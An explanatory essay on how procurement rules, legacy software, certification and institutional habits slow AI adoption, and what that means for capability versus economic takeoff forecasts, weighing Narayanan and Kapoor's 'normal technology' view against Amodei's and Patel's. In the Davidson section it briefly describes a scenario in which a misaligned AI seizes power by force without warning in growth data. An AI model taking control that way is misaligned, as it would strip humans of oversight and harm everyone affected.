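# How old software, procurement rules, certification and geopolitics slow the adoption of advanced AI, and what that does to takeoff forecasts

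## What adoption friction is, and what takeoff forecasts predict

Adoption friction is anything other than a model's lack of ability that delays or limits its use. For example, a government agency might pay pensions with a program from the 1970s, written in a language that few of its staff still read. Even if an AI model could rewrite that program in a few days, the agency would have to keep running the old code until it had completed several other steps. It first has to buy the service under public procurement rules, which fix who may bid and how the agency picks a winner. An official then has to formally accept the security risk of running the new program, which the US federal government calls authorisation to operate. Staff then have to check that the new program pays the right sums to the right people, including in unusual cases that the old program handles but nobody documented. A better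 model may well shorten this testing, but it is much less clear that it would shorten procurement or security acceptance.

The agency is invented, but real organisations have the same problem. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the enormous costs of not modernising it are now apparent. Old software or hardware that an organisation depends on and finds hard to change is usually called a legacy system.

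Invention is the creation of a new method or capability, application is the building of a usable product on it, and diffusion is the spread of that product into regular use across firms, agencies and countries. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates the sequence with a new language model, a legal research tool that runs on the model, and the widespread adoption of that tool by law firms. Diffusion involves both individual and collective change. One lawyer can learn the tool in an afternoon, but changing what courts accept requires the agreement of many other people. Most of the delays that matter here are collective.

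Friction is harder to separate from lack of ability than the definition suggests. If the pension agency rejects the new program because it garbles one record in two hundred, the reason may be institutional caution, a model that isn't good enough, or, often, both. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as "jagged". Leading systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet have trouble recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. Long workflows are what an agency wants to hand over, so some of what looks like needless delay is a reasonable response to the product.

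The tasks that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time take skilled people at least 16 hours, according to the research group METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), up from nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still directing the work. A person still had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed, according to Help Net Security's article *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

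### Two kinds of takeoff

Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from small to overwhelming. They measure it in two ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same future.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured capability by the clock: how long it takes to get from machines at roughly human level to machines far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, gives his ranges. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The same notes give the equation behind them:

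rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Neither term includes purchasing delays at, say, a pension agency. Friction can slow a capability takeoff only if it reduces optimisation power, for instance by depriving model developers of chips, electricity or revenue.

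Economic takeoff is measured by growth in output. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for it, which Kokotajlo quotes in a study for the research group AI Impacts. Takeoff is slow if the world economy completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than recent growth, since doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, and the world economy has lately grown at about 3%.

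A fast economic takeoff may have precedents. Kokotajlo searched estimates of gross world product for times that met Christiano's test for a fast takeoff, in which the economy doubles in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases. One falls between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other, based on much sparser records, falls between 10,000 and 4000 BC and coincides with the beginning of agriculture. The evidence is thin because neither period has national accounts, but it suggests that no fast takeoff has occurred in the last five thousand years.

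Tom Davidson has done the most to distinguish economic takeoff from capability takeoff. His *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) measures economic takeoff as the time from 5% annual growth to 20%, and capability takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. It weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. Davidson counts AI as able to readily perform a task only if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable, and would take an organisation less than a year if it made them a priority. His capability measure therefore already includes a modest amount of friction. He considers his economic measures less reliable than his capability measure because they leave out various possible delays.

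Davidson argues that either capability takeoff or economic takeoff could be the faster of the two. In one of his cases, capability rises fast, but regulations, safety concerns and other bottlenecks keep advanced AI out of the economy and give way only over decades, so economic takeoff is slow. In the other, adoption delays shorten as the systems improve, and economic takeoff is faster than capability takeoff. While adoption lags, an overhang builds up, meaning a gap between what available AI could do and what people use it for. The larger the overhang when the obstacles give way, the more abrupt the change. In Davidson's most extreme case, regulation leaves AI with almost no economic effect until a misaligned system takes power by force, so there would be no warning in growth statistics.

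A small change in AI's growth rate can change the result of Christiano's test. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* treats AI as a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is the sum of human and AI output, and it assumes AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output also reaches 100, since the total then goes from 200 to 400. Four years earlier, AI output was a little over 1 and the total was about 101. The economy therefore grew by a factor of 1.98 over those four years, just short of the doubling the test requires for a slow takeoff. The takeoff counts as fast even though AI improved at a steady rate. If AI output grew 2.5-fold each year instead, the economy would easily meet the requirement.

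Adding friction to that example can make takeoff look faster or slower, depending on how the friction ends, although people commonly assume it only slows takeoff. If friction keeps AI out of most workplaces for years and then disappears suddenly, the economy grows even more slowly in the years before the one-year doubling, and the takeoff counts even more clearly as "fast". If friction eases gradually, growth spreads out and takeoff looks slower.

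Kokotajlo objects to using output growth as a stand-in for takeoff speed in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Davidson partly agrees, since the economic signs may appear only long after someone has developed dangerous capabilities. That is a good reason to keep two measures, but the economic one is still needed to show what happens to jobs and incomes.

Much public disagreement about AI dates comes from confusing when a capability first exists, when it is put into operational use, and when it measurably affects society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study whose text language models drafted and the researchers checked, separates these three events. It points out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045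 may both be right.

### What friction does to an adoption curve

Adoption of a new technology tends to start slowly, speed up and then level off. The standard description is the logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(-r(t - t0)))

Here A(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by time t, and K is the ceiling, the share that will ever adopt. The midpoint, t0, is when adoption reaches half of K. The rate is r, and adoption takes about 4.4/r years to rise from 10% to 90% of K.

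Friction may change the adoption curve's midpoint (t0), rate (r) or ceiling (K). If every agency has to wait two years for the first authorisation, t0 moves two years later and the curve keeps its shape. If inspectors have to certify each installation separately, r falls. A ban on certain uses, or a border that the service cannot cross, lowers K. The table shows these effects for a hypothetical technology with a ceiling of 80%, a rate of 0.8 and a midpoint in year 5.

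| Case | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added friction | 40% | 79% | 80% |
| Midpoint two years later | 13% | 73% | 80% |
| Rate halved, same starting level | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Ceiling halved | 20% | 39% | 40% |

(Halving the rate from the same starting level also pushes the midpoint back, from year 5 to year 10.)

In year 10, the technology that spreads slowly and the one with the low ceiling have nearly the same level of adoption, but only the first is still rising. A single survey from that year could not distinguish them. Real surveys taken at one point in time have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that over half the population used AI in some countries, while adoption probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Those low figures might reflect a late start, a slow climb or a ceiling, and each would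 lead to a very different forecast.

The curve has two weaknesses for this purpose. It treats the technology as fixed, but the model an agency installs may be several generations better than the one it first looked at, so K and r can rise along the way. It also counts adopters without measuring how deeply each one uses the technology, so a clerk who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts the same as an agency that has rebuilt its payment system.

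### Why the slowest step matters so much

The other piece of mathematics concerns a single project rather than a population. Suppose AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone. Then, for the project as a whole:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 - p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose the pension agency's project would take 50 months without AI, with 40 for rewriting code and 10 for buying, authorising and testing, so p is 0.8. If AI does the rewriting ten times faster, those 40 months become 4 and the project takes 14 months, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did the rewriting instantly, the other 10 months would remain, so the project could never be more than 5 times faster. A step that limits the whole project because nobody can speed it up is called a bottleneck.

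The result depends heavily on p. If the proportions are reversed, with 10 months of rewriting and 40 of everything else, the same tenfold improvement makes the project only 1.2 times faster. Once AI has sped up the rewriting, reforms that shorten the remaining work become more valuable. In the original example, with rewriting down to 4 months, halving the other 10 brings the total to 9 months, a speed-up of 5.6, which is more than an infinitely fast model could achieve by itself.

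Economists find similar ceilings for whole economies. In the growth model that Davidson uses, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed, because thinking cannot replace physical inputs, such as the materials for a house. Further growth requires more capital or better technology. Cognitive labour can itself help improve technology, so the fourfold limit is not permanent.

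The same doubt applies to the formula, which holds if the steps come one after another and p stays constant. An agency will do better than the formula predicts if it tests each module while the model rewrites the next, and worse if it receives ten times as much new code and has to review all of it by hand. The largest question is whether AI can also shorten the slow part, by drafting the security documents, writing the tests or finding a way around the obstacle. According to Sarma and colleagues, people who believe in rapid diffusion expect highly capable systems to solve their own deployment bottlenecks. Nobody has yet seen a system capable enough to settle the question, and current adoption figures are weak evidence either way.

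So people can agree on every formula above and still make very different forecasts for the coming decades. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that institutions determine how quickly AI has effects, because the main limits lie outside the AI systems and better models do not remove them. Others expect adoption to be fast but not instant, with competition and help from AI itself shortening the delays but not eliminating them. A third group expects takeoff to begin inside the laboratories, where AI speeds up AI research and outside delays have little effect.

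## The case that institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. The title misleads people because the essay also counts electricity and the internet as "normal", and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may change society about as deeply as electricity did. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the change to take decades rather than months or years.

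Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, and they explained why a month later in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Because their forecast doesn't depend on capabilities stalling, neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. On this account, we can infer very little from METR's lengthening time horizons about when a pension agency will replace its software.

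### Speed limits from the laboratory to the workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor treat invention and application as separate stages, and split diffusion into early adoption, in which individuals learn to use a product, and adaptation, in which organisations, professions and laws change around it. Narayanan uses programming as an example in his slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. In programming, early adoption means individuals making simple apps with an AI code editor, and adaptation would mean extremely personalised software.

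Each stage slows for a different reason. Invention slows when the missing knowledge isn't in any dataset. A laboratory can buy more chips, but it can't hurry a drug trial or read know-how that a company never wrote down. Application slows because a product has to do reliably what the model can do some of the time. Self-driving cars could handle ordinary roads years before companies were willing to run them without a safety driver, because finding the rare situations they couldn't handle took an enormous amount of driving. Early adoption depends on how quickly people change their habits. Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often requires agreement from people who have no particular reason to agree.

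Speeding up one stage of a process doesn't remove the limits on the others. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI is entering workplaces already full of technology and regulation. Earlier software has taken many of the easy gains, so the tasks that AI speeds up are unlikely to be the bottlenecks. In some fields, competition also cancels the gains. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many motions, the judge has twice as much to read and the verdict comes no sooner.

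The limits are tightest where mistakes can kill. One of the essay's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by Epic, a large American maker of medical records software. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis. Errors like that tend to come to light only when somebody tests the product on hospital patients, which takes time however good the model is. Certification rules then add further delays. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that tools for making high-stakes predictions about individuals still mostly use decades-old statistical methods such as regression.

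The safety argument is convincing for sepsis, but most paid work isn't safety-critical, and even in a hospital much of it is mundane. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, including those who used it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Caution about diagnosis evidently didn't stop doctors from using AI for paperwork, so the safety argument alone can't support a forecast that adoption across the whole economy will take decades.

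### Why benchmark scores don't measure usefulness

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but law firms did not replace their lawyers. The essay argues that this is because the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which is a strength of language models, and barely tests the skills lawyers use every day.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since developed the point with several colleagues in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. A benchmark task must be specified precisely and have an answer that can be checked automatically. Those properties also make a task easy to train on, so scores rise fastest on work that least resembles an ordinary job. Software maintainers would reject many of the AI-written fixes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Reliability has also improved much more slowly than average accuracy.

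They also note that benchmarks can understate what AI can do. Some tasks are too expensive to run hundreds of times, such as building a working C compiler with Claude, which cost about $20,000 in February 2026. An agent may also fail a test because it gets stuck on a CAPTCHA. So benchmark scores are a poor guide to usefulness in either direction, and the argument is not a claim that AI is overrated.

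### The adoption figures behind the essay

The essay's main adoption figures come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most didn't use it much. It assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours, which implied a productivity gain of less than 1%. The study also found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20% of adults in its first three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the comparison ignores hours of use, and that personal computers were expensive while anyone can use a chatbot for free.

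Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's later argument depends on the difference between diffusion and deployment, which only makes a capability available. ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had been available for almost a year when they reported that fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They make a similar criticism of the famous chart showing ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. That is long enough for curious people to try a product but far too short for them to reorganise their work around it. A year later the number of users had apparently only doubled, to 200 million.

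Later events have weakened some of that evidence. ChatGPT's growth picked up again, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put weekly users at 800 million in October 2025. The thinking-model figure is a bigger problem for the thesis, because the guide also reports that use of the thinking models rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to think, which required no institutional reform. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably answer that this is why they treat products as a separate stage from models, but it does show that a badly designed menu can cause what looks like slow human habit.

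### Forty years to electrify the factory

The historical case rests largely on the economic historian Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Computers were widespread by then, but the productivity statistics did not show gains from them. David argued that economists should have expected this, because the same thing had happened with the dynamo (the electric generator).

Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations, in London and New York, in 1882. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. The large gain in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's stations. David calculated that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in productivity that decade.

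The way steam-powered factories worked helps explain why it took so long. One large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Owners built factories with several storeys to keep machines near the shaft, and made the buildings strong enough to carry its weight. The machines that needed the most power stood closest to the engine, regardless of the order of production. If one part of the shaft needed repair, many machines had to stop.

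Early adopters often replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. The owner could then remove the shafts, put up a light single-storey building, arrange machines in the order that materials moved through them, and stop one without stopping the rest. But that required a new factory, architects and engineers who knew how to design it, and workers who knew how to run it. The old steam plants still worked, so scrapping them early rarely paid. Cheap power from regional utilities also arrived late, as real prices began to fall substantially only around the First World War.

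Electrification closely matches the essay's stages, but it is only one case. The economist Paul Krugman calls it a good example but gives two others that he thinks deserve equal weight. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without any radical new technology, and the boom that information technology drove in the 1990s and 2000s faded disappointingly early. Diane Coyle (2024), another economist, generalises that technological advances rarely bring immediate improvements in living standards. For AI, I would say only that history makes a long lag plausible, because we can't assume the lag will last as many years as it did in earlier cases.

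### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), explain how a useful technology can make the statistics look worse at first. Firms that adopt it spend heavily on redesigning processes, retraining staff and cleaning up data. National accounts count the wages but mostly miss the asset that those wages pay for:

total output = measured output + value of unmeasured investment

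Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For two years, 10 of them rebuild the firm's processes around AI instead, and their work is worth what it costs. In year 3 they return to their old jobs, and the new processes raise output by 6%.

| Year | Workers rebuilding | Measured output | Unmeasured investment | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
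| 2 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 106 | 0 | 106 |

Measured productivity falls 10% in year 1 and rises almost 18% in year 3. Actual productivity is flat and then rises 6%, and that 6% is partly a return on the 20 units of effort that the firm invested, which the accounts never recorded as capital. Plotted over time, the measured figures look roughly like a letter J.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level after adjusting for the unmeasured investment that went with computer hardware and software. They inferred the value of that investment from stock market prices, so overpriced shares would inflate the estimate.

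The J-curve supports the slow-diffusion view less than people sometimes assume. It explains why measured benefits arrive late, but it also means that weak productivity figures today are poor evidence that little is happening. A dip also doesn't guarantee a later rise, because years 1 and 2 would look the same if the firm's new processes had turned out to be useless.

### Diffusion and national power

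The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies similar reasoning to competition between states in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that in past industrial revolutions, a country's rise depended more on how widely it spread general-purpose technologies, those with uses across most of the economy, than on whether it dominated the newest industries, as is commonly held.

Ding's clearest case is the late nineteenth century. Germany led in chemicals, the most glamorous science-based industry of the time, yet the United States became the leading economic power. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through one American industry after another, a process that depended on training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. His later example is Japan, which took the lead in parts of electronics in the 1970s and 1980s. Many people expected it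 to overtake the United States, but American firms put computers to use more widely.

Narayanan and Kapoor credit Ding as an influence on their framework. His theory gives institutions a large role because schools, professional standards and links between universities and firms determine how many people can apply an invention. But it rests on three industrial revolutions, and the United States had other advantages, including a huge home market. The theory is also about which country gains the most power from a technology. If AI spread in eight years instead of forty, the country that adopted it most widely could still gain the most, so Ding's theory could hold even if the slow-diffusion view were wrong about how long adoption takes.

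### A technology that could help install itself

Part of the forty-year delay with electricity was the time it took to build power stations, run wires and put up new buildings. That part does not apply to AI, which reaches users through computers and internet connections that most firms already have. A developer can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready.

The more serious difference is that an AI system can help a firm reorganise around it, whereas an electric motor could not redraw the factory's floor plan or retrain the foreman. The system can write the code that connects it to the firm's records, draft new procedures and coach the staff, and it may get better at all of this every year. In the example above, if AI did half of the rebuilding work, the firm would need to move 5 workers rather than 10, and the dip in measured output would shrink from 10%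 to 5%. More firms would then find the change worth making. New firms could also organise around AI from the start, with no old process to replace.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point about delivery, writing in the guide that instant deployment probably made diffusion slightly faster. Someone who heard about the internet in the early 1990s might have waited years for the price of a computer to fall, and practised at work or at a friend's house in the meantime. With AI there is no such delay, and people have to decide about each new capability as soon as they hear of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is why adoption feels so much faster than it is. They offer no measurement to support their judgement that the effect on diffusion was slight.

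Those who argue that institutions set the pace don't accept that AI can install itself, because they think the main limits lie outside the AI system. They see the industry's behaviour as support for this view, since OpenAI now sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, instead of waiting for a smarter model to make such help unnecessary.

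The reply is stronger for decisions than for the work that leads up to them. Even if AI prepared all of the pension agency's paperwork, an official would still have to answer for the decision if payments went wrong. How much time the agency would save depends on whether the delay came from preparing the paperwork or from waiting for the official to act on it, which no general theory of diffusion can settle.

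### What Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded since

Their most important concession, in a footnote to the guide, is that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if developers achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds successively better AI. They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement.

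By May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted mounting evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck or confused. They said so in a post that otherwise criticized Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for $916. They still doubted that AI could take over research, and in August they published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

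In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI was really normal. He accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the labour market, citing average economic growth and unemployment below 5%, but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They replied that their case on misuse had never relied on slow diffusion, because an attacker doesn't need to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. They rely instead on society's ability to defend itself and recover. For takeoff forecasts, this means friction could hold back the benefits of AI for years while doing little to delay some of the harms.

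Two of their side predictions are more doubtful. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, accepts that they may be nearly right about labour up to 2035 but argues that both side predictions are failing. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers did. Giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's own interests, so this result weakens the prediction without strictly contradicting it.

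The claim about pace is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the core of their thesis, that a long causal chain separates capabilities from effects, as almost tautological, and they decline to give scenarios for 2035 or 2045. But a long chain could take five or forty years to work through. They expect decades because of the historical cases and their reading of the adoption data, so someone could accept every link in the chain and still reject their timescale.

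They have kept that expectation. In *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025) they wrote that even very general AI would need many complementary innovations before it raised productivity, and that diffusion happens at human and societal speeds. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeated in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will. The same post announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They list the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the subjects on which they now want evidence.

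## The case that adoption will be fast but not instant

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI will spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not infinitely fast. He expects two steep exponential curves, one for growth in what models can do and another, trailing behind it, for growth in their use. He described this view in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, and placed it between two extremes that he admitted were caricatures. In one, AI spreads through the economy so slowly that progress in the laboratories hardly matters. In the other, AI starts improving itself and is building megastructures around the sun almost at once.

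He also sells the product, and Anthropic's investors want to hear that customers will adopt it quickly. Any seller would also rather blame a slow sale on delays in the customer's legal department than on the product. His account of large firms is still useful because he talks to them every day, but it needs checking against evidence from people who don't work for him.

### What a large firm has to do first

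Amodei's main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and changing software on a developer's instructions. It is easy to set up, and he sees no good reason for a developer at a large company to start using it later than one at a startup. Yet he says individual enthusiasts and young startups adopt such tools many months before, say, a large food company does.

At a large company, lawyers have to review the purchase, and security and compliance staff have to approve the tool. The company's leaders, who are far removed from AI research, have to decide that it is worth perhaps $50 million, explain the decision to managers two levels down, and plan how to roll the tool out to 3,000 developers. Staff also have to handle fiddly jobs, such as changing security permissions or rewriting an old program that checks software before release, which Claude can do once someone asks it to.

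Even so, Amodei told Patel that many firms find Claude Code so productive that they shortcut their usual procurement process and move much faster than when Anthropic sold them only access to its models for use in their own software. If he is right, how long adoption is delayed depends partly on the quality of the product, contrary to Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

Amodei expects some delay even for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do any digital work. He guesses that such AI could multiply revenue by three to five, or perhaps ten, each year once revenue is in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Tripling every year would turn $300 billion into $2.7 trillion in two years, and a tenfold rise would turn it into $3 trillion in one. That fits his other estimate, that trillions in revenue would come one or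 two years after such AI, or possibly as many as five.

Some benefits would take longer. Amodei points out that Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after a vaccine was invented. He expects the whole economy to grow 10–20% a year. Even at the top of that range, his "extremely fast" adoption could count as a slow takeoff on Christiano's test.

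Anthropic's spending is better evidence of what Amodei believes than his forecasts are. The company has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead, and he says it would go bankrupt if it bought enough for tenfold growth and got fivefold. He has therefore bought less than his most optimistic forecast would need, and will lose sales if customers come faster than he planned. Patel also thought this caution made sense, but because he expects the geniuses to take much longer to arrive.

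### "Diffusion is cope"

"Cope" is slang for a comforting excuse. Patel argued in the interview, and two months earlier in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, that people blame slow diffusion when the real problem is that the models can't do the work.

Patel compares AI with a new employee. Employers can't easily tell which candidates are good, a bad hire is expensive, and a new person needs months to learn how the firm works. An AI as capable as a person should be much easier to take on. It could read all of the firm's messages and files within minutes, and once the firm had vetted one copy, it could start as many more as it liked. Despite these difficulties with people, firms hire them all the time, and the world pays more than $50 trillion a year in wages. If AI could do the same work, Patel says, firms would already be spending trillions on it. He quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes,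 who asks how skilled and enterprising immigrants manage to join an economy immediately, and who expects human-level AI to do the same things they do.

Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. In his essay, he describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this was a textbook problem. Patel thought this missed the point, because nobody will build a separate training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. A person picks up hundreds of such things from a few corrections.

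Patel's own office is an even better example, because it has no procurement department to slow adoption. He has spent years trying to build AI tools for jobs that need only text, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He rates the models at about seven out of ten on that task, and he can't coach them to improve the way he could coach an employee, so he still hires people.

Amodei concedes much of this. He told Patel that today's models are not human-level AI, and that their unreliable use of ordinary computer programs is "actually blocking deployment". He recalled scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, rising from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months. But he doubts that learning on the job is essential, because developers rarely complain that Claude Code lacks experience of their company. Patel replied that software is a special case, because the code itself records most of what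 a newcomer needs to know.

So they agree that the models lack important abilities, but disagree about how long firms would take to adopt AI that had them. The comparison with hiring is weaker than it looks. Hiring works smoothly because employment law, payroll systems, references, professional licences and a settled idea of who is to blame for an employee's mistakes already exist. Where those arrangements don't fit, even brilliant immigrants have to wait, and a foreign surgeon may spend years requalifying. Identical copies of a model also make identical mistakes. Installing ten thousand copies of a flawed model would cause a bank far more trouble than hiring one careless clerk, so its security staff have good reason to test the model for longer.

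Patel also replies that if established firms don't want the geniuses, the geniuses can start their own company. That could work well in software or consulting. It wouldn't speed up adoption at a pension agency, which has no competitors, and Patel accepts that a new drug company would still have to wait for clinical trials.

### An AI that joins like a remote employee

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already tried to explain how companies could avoid most of the work of installing AI. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new hire who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read any of the company's documents. He thought developers needed to give the model that background, let it work on a problem for weeks instead of minutes, and teach it to use a computer as a person does. The result would be a "drop-in remote worker" that could join video calls,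 message colleagues, use the firm's existing software and finish long projects on its own. He thought this could happen by 2027.

Firms have to redesign their work around weaker models, a tedious effort that Aschenbrenner called "schlep". An AI remote worker would fit into existing jobs, so firms could skip most of the schlep. He thought firms might still be integrating the weaker models when the remote worker arrived, in which case the economic value of AI would jump (the overhang again).

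Suppose a firm needs 6 months to approve an AI system and another 12 to reorganise around it. With a weaker model, it gets the full benefit after 18 months, but with an AI that works as a true remote worker, it might need only the 6 months for approval. If the remote worker goes on sale while the firm is halfway through reorganising, much of the money it has spent is wasted. A manager who believes Aschenbrenner therefore has a good reason to delay the project, and from outside that delay would look just like institutional sluggishness.

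The 6 months are harder to get rid of. A human contractor who works remotely for a bank still needs a contract, a background check and an account with limited permissions. An AI contractor would also have to go through legal review, security and compliance, which make up much of Amodei's list. Aschenbrenner accepts that society's choices or regulation could easily slow the rollout in medicine and law.

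### How to tell friction from missing ability

Low use of AI doesn't show which side is right. As a rough approximation:

share of work done with AI = share AI can do well enough × share of that work where nothing else prevents its use

Suppose a survey finds that firms use AI for 12% of their work. Models might be able to do only 12% of it, with firms using them for all of that. Or models might be able to do 60%, with firms allowing only a fifth of that. These cases lead to different forecasts. If all obstacles to adoption vanished tomorrow, use would stay at 12% in the first case and rise to 60% in the second. If models became able to do all the work but the obstacles stayed the same, use would rise to 100% in the first case but only to 20% in the second.

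To separate the explanations, one of the two factors has to change while the other stays still.

| What to look for | If friction is the main limit | If missing ability is the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small and large firms can buy the same easily installed tool | Small firms adopt it much sooner | Both adopt it slowly |
| A better model comes out and no rules change | Use hardly moves | Use jumps |
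| Rules loosen and the model stays the same | Use jumps | Use hardly moves |
| No better model appears for two years | Use keeps climbing | Use levels off |
| People can use whatever they like | They use AI heavily | They use it lightly |

Patel's office fits the last row, which suggests that the tools lack the necessary ability. But it is one small business, and someone more skilled with the tools might get more out of them.

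Other factors could affect the results of all these tests. Large firms tend to have older and messier software, so the same model may be less useful to them. New models often come with a lower price or a better interface. And if firms take procurement shortcuts for an especially good product, as Amodei says they do, a better model gets through procurement faster even when the written rules stay the same. A jump in use after a release would then show that ability mattered, but partly because it sped up procurement.

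### Claude Code as a test

Comparing small firms with large ones supports Amodei. *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026), a survey of software engineers by the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, put use of Claude Code at 75% in the smallest companies and teams, far ahead of any other tool. At large companies, GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, was used more. Lack of awareness is unlikely to explain the difference, since Claude Code had become the most-used tool overall only nine months after its launch (Sawers, 2026).

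But the large companies had not rejected AI. *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of over 10,000 developers by JetBrains, which sells its own AI coding tools. It found that 90% regularly used at least one AI tool at work. Copilot's share was 29% overall and 40% in companies with more than 5,000 employees. The Pragmatic Engineer attributes Copilot's strength in large companies to Microsoft's skill at selling to them and bundling Copilot with its other products. So the gap between small and large firms mostly reflects how hard it is to displace an existing supplier, which is a milder form of friction than being unable to use AI at all.

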